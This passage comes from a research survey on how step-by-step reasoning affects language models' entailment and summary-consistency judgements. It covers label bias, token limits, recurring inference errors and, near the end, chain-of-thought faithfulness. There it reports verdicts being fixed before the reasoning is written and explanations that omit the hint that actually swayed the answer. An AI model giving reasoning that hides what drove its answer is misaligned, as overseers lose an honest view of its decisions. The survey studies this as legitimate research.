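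Wrong answers matched each other more often with thinking in all ten of his comparisons. The pattern persisted on questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so it doesn't arise just because thinking leaves the hardest questions unsolved. If entailment judgements behave similarly, agreement among repeated runs of a reasoning model is weaker evidence that the verdict is right.

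### Direct answers that favour one label

A model can score low on direct answers because it keeps giving the same label. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, gave Qwen3.5 models logic problems whose answer was "true", "false" or "unknown". They took the answer with the highest log-probability as the model's verdict. On one set of 1,000 problems, the nine-billion-parameter model's verdict was "unknown" 999 times. Each label was correct for a third of the problems, so the model's accuracy was 33.3%. An experimenter could easily have concluded from this score that the model was unable to do logic.

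Yan and colleagues then added a constant to the score of each label, using the same constants for every problem. They chose the constants so that the three labels came out about equally often on a separate set of problems, without looking at the correct answers. In this example the correct answer is "true":

| | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | −5.89 | −6.18 | −3.49 |
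| Constant added | +3.25 | +1.55 | 0 |
| Score after correction | −2.64 | −4.63 | −3.49 |

The original verdict is "unknown", and the corrected one is "true". The constants are the same for every problem, so they can't add information about any particular one. They help only if the model already gave "true" a relatively higher score on the problems where that was the correct answer.

Accuracy on this set rose to 60.2%. On the formal entailments of ProofWriter, the correction raised accuracy from 33.4% to 67.8%, and 25 unlabelled examples produced nearly all of that gain. On the second round of ANLI, the four-billion-parameter model improved from 47.8% to 57.1%. The larger model already scored 63.8% on ANLI and gained nothing. The correction did not help the older Pythia models on ProofWriter.

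If a step-by-step prompt had raised Qwen3.5-9B's ProofWriter score by 34 points, many readers would have credited the reasoning. Yan and colleagues didn't test such a prompt, so their results don't show how often avoiding the bias explains a published gain. They suggest that written reasoning may help partly by avoiding the bias, but call this speculative.

The correction also requires knowing how common each label is. All of their test sets had equal shares of each label, whereas more than 90% of the SummEval summaries are consistent. Forcing a judge to split its verdicts evenly on those 850 summaries would make it reject at least 345 consistent ones.

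### Replies without a readable verdict

Vaddi's test on contracts counted a reply as wrong if the scoring program could not recognise a verdict in it. In that test, the step-by-step prompt raised the accuracy of Nemotron-9B, a small Nvidia model, from 10.1% to 54.4%. Guessing among the three possible verdicts would score about 33%, so misreading the contracts probably does not explain the 10.1%. Averaged over all of Vaddi's prompts, about 30% of the model's replies on this dataset had no recognisable verdict.

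Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 13% of its replies unreadable, gained 14 points. Llama 3.2 3B gained 16 points from a direct score of 27.3%. Nearly all of its replies were readable, so it may have scored low because it chose a rare label too often. These three models account for almost all of the average gain in his study. The other six averaged 68.3% with the direct prompt and 68.6% with the step-by-step one.

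Vaddi allowed 128 tokens for a direct reply and 512 for a step-by-step one, so a model that began explaining itself under the direct prompt could have run out of room. With reasoning models, the limit usually hurts the other condition. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave Qwen3-8B the same limit with thinking on and off, on the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K. At 256 tokens, the limit cut off 98.6% of the replies with thinking. Accuracy was 18.0% with thinking and 87.5% without. They break down accuracy with thinking as follows:

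$$\text{accuracy} = F \cdot a_{\text{finished}} + (1 - F) \cdot a_{\text{cut off}}$$

*F* is the share of replies that finish within the limit, and the two *a* terms are the accuracy of finished and cut-off replies. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of replies finished. Of the finished replies, 99.0% were right, compared with 31.8% of those cut off. Overall accuracy was therefore 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%, compared with 93.1% without thinking. Scores with and without thinking became equal only at a limit of 2,048 tokens. Larger models did worse under a tight limit because they wrote longer traces. At 512 tokens, a 27-billion-parameter model scored 18.4% with thinking and 95.5% without.

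A length limit can also make reasoning look helpful if replies that are cut off before answering aren't counted as wrong. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash the car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model usually recommended walking. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it did so in 45–95% of replies with thinking, depending on the prompt, compared with 85–100% without. Jo measured how often the model gave the wrong answer, so replies with no answer improved the result, and 31 of the 35 such replies had run out of tokens. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096, every reply finished and the apparent benefit of thinking disappeared.

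An experimenter can avoid missing verdicts by stopping the reasoning at the limit and making the model answer, but the verdict then rests on unfinished reasoning. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) used this approach to compare two training methods for small models. On one dataset, the model trained with the first method reached the limit 25.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the model trained with the second. Any difference in their scores could therefore come from how often each model had to answer early.

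### Step-by-step prompts for models that already reason

A model that reasons by default gains little from being told to. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked eight models each of 198 difficult science questions 25 times. Compared with a request to answer directly, "think step by step" raised the average score by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models, and lowered it by 3.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With this instruction, the three models took 20–80% longer to reply.

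Among the ordinary models, the chain-of-thought prompt raised the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5% and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%. But the direct prompt told the models to answer "without any explanation or thinking", and many ordinary models write out a few steps when they get no instruction either way. Some of the gain therefore reflects the direct prompt preventing steps the models would otherwise have written. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that models also write out steps unprompted on mathematics problems, and suggests that explicitly asking for steps may now interfere with reasoning the model would have done anyway.

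Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, compared the two prompts on an NLI task about clinical trials and patients. They used 40 items and collected ten replies to each. The scores are accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Type | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 23.3 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 28.5 | 28.5 |
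| o3 | Reasoning | 22.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 10.5 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 17.5 | 23.3 |

The prompt changed nothing for Gemini and almost nothing for o3. DeepSeek-R1 gained five points, nearly all on ten items about cause and effect, where its accuracy rose from 31% to 50%.

All of the scores are below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, and the labels may be part of the reason. In one of the cause-and-effect items, the premise is that 40% of wounds healed within two weeks of treatment with a cream, and the hypothesis is that the cream speeds up healing. There was no comparison group, so the premise doesn't show whether it does. Jullien and colleagues define a contradiction as a pair of statements that can't both be true, which makes this pair neutral, and their discussion describes a "neutral" reply as correct.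 But their template labels every item of this kind a contradiction. DeepSeek-R1's gain might therefore only mean that the prompt brought its answers closer to a questionable label.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Kou and colleagues ran one of the cleanest comparisons so far in their study of how models read "some" and "or". They tested the Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using the same weights and sampling settings. The prompts differed only in an empty thinking block that switched thinking off. They checked the result with two other ways of switching it off, and they set no limit on the length of the thinking. They also compared a sentence telling the model to consider the speaker's intent with a neutral sentence of the same length about reasoning carefully, which let them separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of adding any text.

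A test of step-by-step prompts should also include a prompt that neither requests nor forbids reasoning, since many models reason a little on their own. Experimenters who train a model should tune the settings separately for the version that gives only verdicts. They should also include a version that gives its verdict before the explanation.

Experimenters should report how often the model gives each label under each prompt. If one label makes up nearly all of the direct answers, a correction like Yan and colleagues' can show whether the model already had the information it needed, as long as the experimenters know roughly how common each label should be.

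They should also give the number of replies without a verdict for each prompt, as Althoubi does by printing the share of answered questions beside every accuracy figure. The rule for scoring those replies can decide the result. Suppose a step-by-step prompt produces these verdicts on 200 summaries:

| Summaries | Judged consistent | Judged inconsistent | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 consistent | 80 | 10 | 10 |
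| 100 inconsistent | 30 | 60 | 10 |

The step-by-step prompt's balanced accuracy is 70% if replies without a verdict count as wrong, 75% if the scoring program treats anything other than a clear "consistent" as "inconsistent", and 77.8% if the experimenter drops the replies without a verdict. A direct prompt that always produces a verdict and scores 73% would beat the step-by-step prompt under the first rule and lose to it under the other two.

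## The invalid inferences models make while explaining themselves

Accuracy scores show how often models reach the wrong verdict, but not why. To find out why, several groups of researchers have read models' replies or built test items that isolate one kind of inference. Most of this work dates from 2023, and newer tests cover only some of the errors. Written reasoning seems to help models find unsupported statements in summaries, but it made ChatGPT much worse at a few inferences that almost everyone gets right.

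### Shared wording taken for support

An article reported that people on Centrelink payments, a form of Australian welfare, made up half of the income of the company Radio Rentals. A summary left out "half of", which implied that they made up all of it. Luo and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged this summary consistent with the article. The rest of the summary sentence matches the article almost word for word, and the researchers conclude that ChatGPT mistook the shared wording for entailment.

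When ChatGPT was shown the same sentence next to a correct one, it chose the correct one and explained that the other lacked "the crucial information about the proportion of income". The printed prompt for the failed judgement doesn't ask for reasoning, so the example can't show whether writing out its steps would have helped ChatGPT catch the error.

They also asked ChatGPT to rate summaries from 1 to 10. On the FRANK dataset, its ratings correlated with people's judgements at 0.50 for summaries in the style of CNN and Daily Mail, which copy heavily, and at 0.34 for XSum summaries, which are more freely worded. A model that relied on shared wording would produce this pattern, but reworded summaries may also be harder to judge.

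Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, found evidence against this explanation in the same version of ChatGPT. They gave it pairs such as "Sue was hungry" and "Someone was hungry", then lengthened the premise to something like "John thought Sue was hungry". This made the two sentences less alike, yet ChatGPT answered "entailment" slightly more often. The result isn't decisive, because the longer premise keeps all the words the sentences originally shared. They also tried part of HANS, a dataset for catching models that rely on shared words, and report no significant effect on ChatGPT. Perhaps shared wording misleads a model mainly when it has to search a long article and stops at the first sentence that looks right.

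ThinknCheck, the one-billion-parameter fact-checker, makes this error although it always writes a rationale first. Rao and colleagues call it the most common error on LLM-AggreFact, at 5.3%. It became more common when they trained the model by rewarding correct verdicts and the right format. That version often answered "yes" when a claim reused the document's phrases, even though the reward required some reasoning before the verdict, so a rationale alone doesn't prevent the error. None of these tests compared how often the same model makes the error with and without written steps.

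### Real evidence for a claim it may not establish

Luo and colleagues' main example of false reasoning concerns an Italian electoral reform. The article reported that the lower house of parliament had given the bill "final approval" by 334 votes to 61. According to the summary, Prime Minister Matteo Renzi had "won the latest stage in a vote in italy's parliament". ChatGPT, prompted to reason step by step, judged the summary consistent with the article because the approval "means that Italian Prime Minister Matteo Renzi has won the latest stage". Luo and colleagues call this inference false because the bill had passed only the lower house and needed the approval of both houses.

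This is a weak example of an invalid inference, because the article doesn't support their objection very well. The sentence they rely on is a general remark that Italian bills often stall because the two houses must pass identical versions. It explains why Renzi wanted to abolish the Senate, and it doesn't imply that this bill was still waiting. The passage they print never states that the bill was Renzi's, but it describes him as wanting to "further transform" the system, which suggests it was. Most readers would probably accept that he had won a vote in parliament. They present the case as one of ChatGPT's failures, so the official label was presumably "inconsistent". Perhaps an annotator objected to "latest stage" because final approval is the last stage.

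Official labels are often open to dispute. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had marked as consistent. GPT-4o suggested possible errors, and the researchers checked each suggestion and found at least one error in 128 of the summaries. They also discarded 181 summaries from their collection because they couldn't settle whether a suggested error was real. One discarded summary stated that an astronaut had left the space station, while the article stated only that "the time came for his departure".

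They give a clearer example of misusing real evidence. An article calls a space mission groundbreaking, and the summary applies the word to research on the samples the mission brought back. Every part of the summary comes from the article, but the article never calls the research groundbreaking.

To find out whether reasoning helps models detect such errors, Peisakhovsky and colleagues had four large models from 2024 list every unsupported statement in a summary. This table compares a prompt without reasoning and a chain-of-thought prompt. "Errors found" is the share of the annotated errors that the model listed, and "Real errors" is the share of its list that was correct, both in per cent:

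| Model | Errors found, direct | Errors found, step by step | Real errors, direct | Real errors, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 | 51 | 70 | 68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 67 | 78 | 66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49 | 54 | 46 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53 | 54 | 50 | 59 |

The average F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.60, one of the larger gains from a step-by-step prompt on any task close to entailment. GPT-4o and Claude improved by finding many more errors, while Gemini and Llama improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms. GPT-4o also decided whether each listed error matched an annotated one, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92 in human checks.

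The models also caught more inconsistent summaries when they had to list the errors than when they only had to say whether the summary was consistent, even though both prompts asked for reasoning. Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that having to find every error makes a model read more thoroughly. In the Renzi example, ChatGPT did not have to list errors, and it gave its verdict before any reasoning.

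### Judging by a different criterion

A model can also reason sensibly about the wrong question. When Luo and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate the consistency of summaries, they defined a 10 in the prompt as a summary containing only statements that the article entailed. One single-sentence summary said that the former footballer Paul Merson was unhappy about Andros Townsend's selection for England the previous week. Three experts had each given it 5 out of 5 for consistency, but ChatGPT gave it 1 out of 10, explaining that "it lacks important details such as the context of the dispute".

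A summary can leave out almost everything and still be consistent with the article, so ChatGPT had judged completeness instead of consistency. One of its complaints is closer to being about consistency. It noted that the summary didn't mention Merson's later praise for Townsend, and in the article Merson says he is "genuinely pleased for him" after Townsend scored for England. ChatGPT presented this as one more missing detail. Someone could argue that the praise made the summary out of date, but Merson could be pleased about the goal without approving of Townsend's selection. The prompt asked for a mark but not for reasoning, and ChatGPT gave the mark first.

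The larger models of 2024 made the same error. Peisakhovsky and colleagues told the models to check only the facts in the summary, then read 100 false alarms from each. One of the two most common kinds was a complaint that the summary left out information. The step-by-step prompt improved the overall results, but the researchers don't report its effect on this kind of error separately.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tests a simpler case on ten openly available models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. A user states "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, whether or not X is true. Across 500 true claims and 500 false ones, the models answered correctly 28 percentage points less often, on average, when the claim was false. The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember that X".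 For "I seriously doubt that X", the models were correct 14 points more often when the claim was false.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. In 42.9% of a sample of replies, the reasoning consisted mainly of checking whether X was true. When X was false, those replies were right only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. Something else about the questions could have caused both the fact-checking and the mistakes, so Nguyen and Salim also varied the instructions. This table gives accuracy on false claims, averaged over the ten models, in per cent:

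| Instruction about fact-checking | "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | "vaguely remember" | "seriously doubt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 33.4 | 69.1 |
| Required | 37.2 | 25.0 | 61.2 |
| Permitted | 56.8 | 39.3 | 72.0 |
| Forbidden | 80.7 | 62.0 | 80.6 |

Forbidding fact-checking removed most of the errors for verbs of belief, so the models could mostly answer the question but had been answering a different one. Requiring fact-checking made them less accurate, which is good evidence that it causes some of the mistakes. The experiments didn't compare replies with and without reasoning, so it is unclear whether the models would do better answering directly. The results also show that shared wording doesn't always pull a model towards "yes", since the question repeats the user's statement almost exactly.

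### Prior knowledge in place of the premise

A model may find entailment merely because it believes the hypothesis. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested for this by breaking the link between premise and hypothesis. They started from pairs such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They then replaced what the premise said about Bush with something random that still made grammatical sense, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis is as true as before, but the premise no longer supports it. (By their own check, about 10% of the new premises still entailed the hypothesis by accident.)

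McKenna and colleagues also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Text-davinci-003 wrongly found entailment in 41.3% of the random pairs whose hypothesis it had called true, and in 18.8% of the others. LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B were also about twice as likely to make this mistake when they had called the hypothesis true. They call this attestation bias, because the models favour statements that their training text probably attests.

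Replacing the original names with random well-known ones reduced the share of valid entailments that text-davinci-003 recognised from 92.3% to 55.3%. The replacements don't affect validity. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference still holds if India becomes Helsinki and rice becomes Granny Smith apples. Some of the model's apparent skill must therefore have come from recognising true statements.

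The four worked examples in their prompts explained the answers, but this did not remove the bias. They ran no matching test without explanations, so it is unclear whether the explanations reduced it. Telling text-davinci-003 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered the two error rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%. The instruction against fact-checking worked much better in Nguyen and Salim's test. Newer models may be better at following such instructions, or a misunderstood question may be easier to correct than the influence of a familiar fact.

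There seems to be no published repeat of the random-premise test on models from 2025 or 2026, but related tests on newer models have found similar errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues read 150 unsupported statements that each model had missed, and the most common kind was a detail that was true but absent from the article. For example, an article might mention a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid, and the summary might correctly name the asteroid as Ryugu. When they replaced each detail of this kind that GPT-4o had missed with a similar but false one, for example by swapping one British city for another, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false details. It might also have caught some of the original errors on a second attempt, but probably far fewer.

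This matters for anyone who uses a model to check summaries. A true but unsupported detail is harmless to a reader who only wants the facts, but it is a serious error in a summary of a particular witness's testimony or a particular contract.

Tests on syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, measure the same tendency. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but the premises don't establish it. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared accuracy on syllogisms where logic and intuition agree with accuracy on those where they conflict. These are the results for six of its 14 models, in per cent:

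| Model | Logic and intuition agree | Logic and intuition conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 98.6 |

Twelve of the 14 models did worse when the two conflicted, and the average gap was about 11 points. The best models had almost no gap, so this is no longer a general weakness of language models. Built-in reasoning doesn't guarantee a small gap. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking and gpt-oss-20b both reason before they answer, but the gap was 28 points for one and less than a point for the other.

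The bias isn't limited to syllogisms. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites earlier work that found it in several rules of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "if". Researchers still consider the problem worth a competition. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one entry, the organisers used 960 syllogisms with equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments among the believable and the unbelievable ones. They scored each system by

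$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + CE)}$$

where *CE* is the content effect, the extent to which a system's accuracy depends on whether the conclusion is believable. A system keeps its full accuracy score only if *CE* is zero.

### Embedded clauses, negation and syllogisms

Some inferences depend on a single word, such as "realised" or "believed" in CommitmentBank. "Allegedly" and "I hope" also leave open whether the rest of the sentence is true. Basmov and colleagues built eleven groups of sentence pairs around such words. In a sample of 1,100 pairs, at least two of three annotators gave the expected label for 97.55% of the pairs.

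They tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT with a direct-answer prompt and with "Let's think step by step". The accuracy, in per cent, for six of the groups was:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princess Mary has given birth | Someone has given birth | Entailment | 53.0 | 7.0 |
| We are happy that Princess Mary has given birth | Someone has given birth | Entailment | 72.3 | 8.0 |
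| I hope Princess Mary has given birth | Someone has given birth | Neutral | 40.0 | 99.0 |
| They were allegedly living in the house | They were living in the house | Neutral | 9.1 | 46.6 |
| She planted blue and purple pansies | She planted pansies | Entailment | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Susan made a dress | Susan made a long dress | Neutral | 42.0 | 53.0 |

With the step-by-step prompt, average accuracy over all eleven groups rose from 36.8% to 48.0%, largely because ChatGPT answered "neutral" much more often, and "neutral" is the correct label in seven of the groups. Average accuracy rose from about 26% to 63% on the "neutral" groups but fell from 56% to 21% on the "entailment" groups. If both labels counted equally, the score would have risen by only about one point, from 40.9% to 42.2%.

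The step-by-step prompt made ChatGPT reject valid inferences as well as invalid ones, much as it did with the ordinary models in Ozeki and colleagues' test. A stricter standard can't explain this caution, because nobody who accepts that Princess Mary has given birth could reasonably doubt that someone has.

Basmov and colleagues also read 55 of ChatGPT's chains of reasoning, five from each group. In 28, both the reasoning and the verdict were wrong, and in 13 both were right. Another 13 reached the right verdict through wrong reasoning, and one reached a wrong verdict after correct reasoning. So half of the 26 correct verdicts came with faulty reasoning. In one of these, the premise was "It was reported that every alien used some quarters" and the hypothesis was "Every alien used coins". ChatGPT correctly answered "neutral", but explained that the hypothesis didn't specify which coins, when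 the actual reason is that a report can be false.

GPT-4 did better on some groups, but it often ignored words like "hope". When it answered directly, its June 2023 version got every pair like "Princess Mary has given birth" right, but it still answered "entailment" 97% of the time when the premise began with a phrase like "I hope" or "I think". The step-by-step prompt was not tested on GPT-4, and models have changed so much since then that these rates don't show how 2026 models perform.

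Negation caused a different problem. In *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) gave models the reasoning steps and asked only for the final "yes" or "no". A typical item asked whether it was plausible that a player of an invented sport, turboglide, had done something, and the steps stated that the action happens in turboglide. The researchers then changed "plausible" to "implausible" in the question, which reverses the answer, but left "plausible" in the worked examples.

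The accuracy of LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model from Meta, fell from 84.9% to 4.9% when the question used the word "implausible" but the worked examples did not. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must have been following a rule that ignored the prefix "im". When the examples also used "implausible", it scored 99.0%. The model most likely copied the link between the steps and the answer from the examples without using the question.

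GPT-4 was far less affected. Its accuracy on the sports items, where it had mostly answered "no" even without the negation, rose from 56.7% to 66.6%, though this varied widely between wordings. In two similar tasks, about occupations and the weights of animals, its accuracy fell by 0.8 and 10.8 points. Ye and colleagues didn't include a version without steps, so their results don't show whether the steps helped. But several models gave the opposite of the answer that followed from the steps, even though the steps were valid.

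With syllogisms, step-by-step prompting produced the opposite of ChatGPT's excessive "neutral" answers. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) gave Google's PaLM 2 models all 64 combinations of premises that a syllogism can have. A conclusion follows from 27 of them, and the best model got about 75% of these right, compared with roughly 50% for people. For the other 37, the correct answer is "nothing follows", which the models almost never gave.

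The models also made some of the same mistakes as people. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. That doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. If there are any bakers, the valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, since the bakers are chemists and not artists. Only 3% of people's answers were correct, and PaLM 2 models of every size also had very low accuracy on this syllogism.

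Eisape and colleagues note that models' failure to answer "nothing follows" was particularly severe with the step-by-step prompt, and that a different prompt could elicit the answer. Their 75-token limit on replies may have contributed, since that is enough to state a conclusion but hardly enough to rule out all eight possible ones. The high scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 syllogisms suggest that the best models have largely overcome such difficulties.

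### Evidence left uncombined, and excessive caution

Some claims need facts from several parts of a document. A model may fail to connect those facts, or may refuse to confirm a claim that the facts support. Rao and colleagues counted both errors in ThinknCheck's replies and put failures to combine evidence at 4.6% on LLM-AggreFact, and excessive caution at 41.4% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

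These two percentages probably can't be compared, because they seem to be shares of different things. The 41.4% is reported as a share of ThinknCheck's errors on SciFact. Adding the 32.8% for mistakes about negation or time gives 74.2%. A model with a balanced accuracy of 64.7% could not get that large a share of all claims wrong, so the 41.4% and the 32.8% must both be shares of errors.

The paper doesn't state whether the 4.6% for failing to combine evidence is a share of ThinknCheck's errors or of all the test claims. A share of all claims is more likely. The most common error on LLM-AggreFact, relying on shared wording, was at 5.3%, so if these were shares of errors, the five named categories could account for at most about a quarter of the model's mistakes. If 4.6% is a share of all claims, ThinknCheck failed to combine evidence on about 1,350 of the 29,300. If it is a share of errors,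 the number is nearer 300, since the model got very roughly a fifth of the claims wrong.

For the claims made from arithmetic problems, the 43.2% for arithmetic mistakes may also be a share of all claims, although Rao and colleagues call it a share of errors. Adding the 3.9% for shared wording and the 0.9% for negation or time gives 48.0%, almost exactly the 47.8% of claims that ThinknCheck got wrong.

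Rao and colleagues sorted the errors only for models trained to write a rationale, so their results can't show whether writing one made either error more or less common. They also used a very small model with special training, so the results may not apply to a large model that is only prompted to reason step by step.

Larger models are often too cautious as well. In Peisakhovsky and colleagues' test, the two common kinds of false alarm were complaints about omissions and missed deductions, where the model flagged a statement that follows directly from the article. People miss deductions too. One article reported that 89 of 157 school closures between the academic years 2006–07 and 2015–16 were in rural areas, and the summary described them as "almost half" of the closures "over the past decade". "Almost half" is wrong, since 89 is more than half of 157, but an earlier annotator had also objected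 to "over the past decade", even though the period covers ten school years.

Whether a model is too cautious can depend on the standard used, as with the literal readings of "some" and "or". But subtraction alone shows that those years make a decade, so that conclusion is supported under any reasonable standard.

The step-by-step prompt had no consistent effect on false alarms. The share of reported errors that were real rose for Gemini and Llama, stayed about the same for GPT-4o, and fell from 78% to 66% for Claude, although Claude also found many more real errors.

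Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that splitting a summary into separate claims, which helped the FIZZ detector, didn't improve on free step-by-step reasoning. Each model broke the summary into short facts, checked them one at a time and merged the results. The average F1 was 0.55, compared with 0.60 for the step-by-step prompt. Most of the difference came from Gemini, which scored 0.42 with the split and 0.57 without it. For GPT-4o and Llama, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other.

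## Whether the verdict depends on the reasoning written before it

A model can write flawless reasoning that has no influence on its verdict. This is certain when the verdict comes first.

### Verdicts that come before their explanations

Luo and colleagues read ChatGPT's replies and found that conclusions at the start were "not rare", even with the step-by-step prompt. For example, the reply about Matteo Renzi's electoral reform opens by calling the summary consistent. It also ends with "Therefore, the answer is yes", so a program that checked only the last line would wrongly classify it as reasoning followed by a verdict.

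This makes their accuracy gain hard to interpret. They don't report how many replies began with the verdict or score those replies separately. Suppose 40% of the replies on CoGenSumm began with it. If reasoning helps only when it comes before the verdict, the other 60% must have gained about 18 points to produce the overall rise of 11, and the benefit of reasoning is larger than the reported figure. But the request for an explanation may instead have improved ChatGPT's verdicts even when they came first, as it seems to have done for the newer models that Sin and colleagues tested. In that case, the written steps may have contributed little.

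Scoring verdict-first and reasoning-first replies separately wouldn't show whether the verdict depends on the reasoning, because ChatGPT may have opened with the verdict mainly when the case was easy. An experimenter would have to enforce the order, for example with separate calls for the reasoning and the verdict. Luo and colleagues suggest that carefully chosen worked examples might also help.

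### Ways to test for dependence

Reasoning that comes first may still make no difference. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer. Information can pass into the written reasoning and from there into the answer, or it can bypass the reasoning altogether. A model could also use both routes at once. Researchers have five main ways to investigate which route matters:

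| Test | What the experimenter does | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once | Whether the rest of the reasoning changed the verdict |
| Altered reasoning | Removes the reasoning or puts a mistake into it | Whether the verdict follows the written text |
| Changed input | Adds a word or a hint to the question and checks whether the explanation mentions it | Whether the explanation reports what influenced the verdict |
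| Probe | Trains a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally | Whether the model already holds information that predicts the verdict |
| Steering | Shifts those activations towards the opposite verdict | Whether that internal information can affect the verdict |

Lanham and colleagues introduced the forced-answer and added-mistake tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. After adding a mistake, they let the model continue from there, so it could correct itself. When its reasoning led to a result that wasn't an answer option, the model often chose the closest option, which suggests it was following what it had written.

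Tests that add a hint to the question go back to another 2023 paper, by Turpin and colleagues. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) summarizes their finding that a model may change its answer because of a hint but never mention the hint in its reasoning. Such a test can show that an explanation is incomplete, but not that the rest of it had no effect.

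Most of these methods treat the reasoning as a whole. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that they can show whether an answer depends on the reasoning, but not how much it depends on each step. For example, a verdict on a summary with four claims might depend entirely on what the model wrote about one of them.

### Evidence that verdicts come early

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced a model to answer before it began reasoning and again after each sentence of its reasoning. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer on only 32% of questions, averaged over four tasks. After its last change of answer, it wrote another 760 tokens on average.

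The average conceals large differences between tasks. This table gives the percentage of questions on which the answer never changed, even briefly:

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | gpt-oss-20b (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.3 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 58.6 | 67.9 | 56.1 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 60.1 | 74.7 |
| Mathematics with numerical answers | 19.4 | 31.2 | 9.9 |

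By this count, Qwen3-4B's answers changed on about 37% of all questions, so the 32% figure presumably excludes changes that lasted only a sentence or two. Excluding tool choices raises the share to about half. The paper's title describes tool choices well but is a poor description of mathematics.

Entailment judgements most resemble the multiple-choice questions, because the model picks from a short list of labels. But a stable verdict means less when there are only two labels. Suppose a model guesses, then reasons to an unrelated verdict. The two answers will match a quarter of the time with four equally common options, and half of the time with two. If the model answers "consistent" in 90% of cases both before and after reasoning, they will match 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). ChatGPT's lean towards "yes" could therefore make its verdicts look as if they were decided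 before the reasoning.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer inside the model. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. One kind asks whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima. Another, logical deduction, is close to formal entailment. The model reads a description of the order of three books on a shelf and must judge whether the black book is the leftmost.

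They recorded each model's activations just after the words "Let's think step by step:", before it had written anything. They then averaged the activations over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

To predict the answer to a new question, the probe measures how closely its activations point in the direction *w*. The score, AUC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In separate tests, they took answers that the model had got right and either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or swapped in reasoning that implied the opposite answer. These are averages over the five models, calculated from their results:

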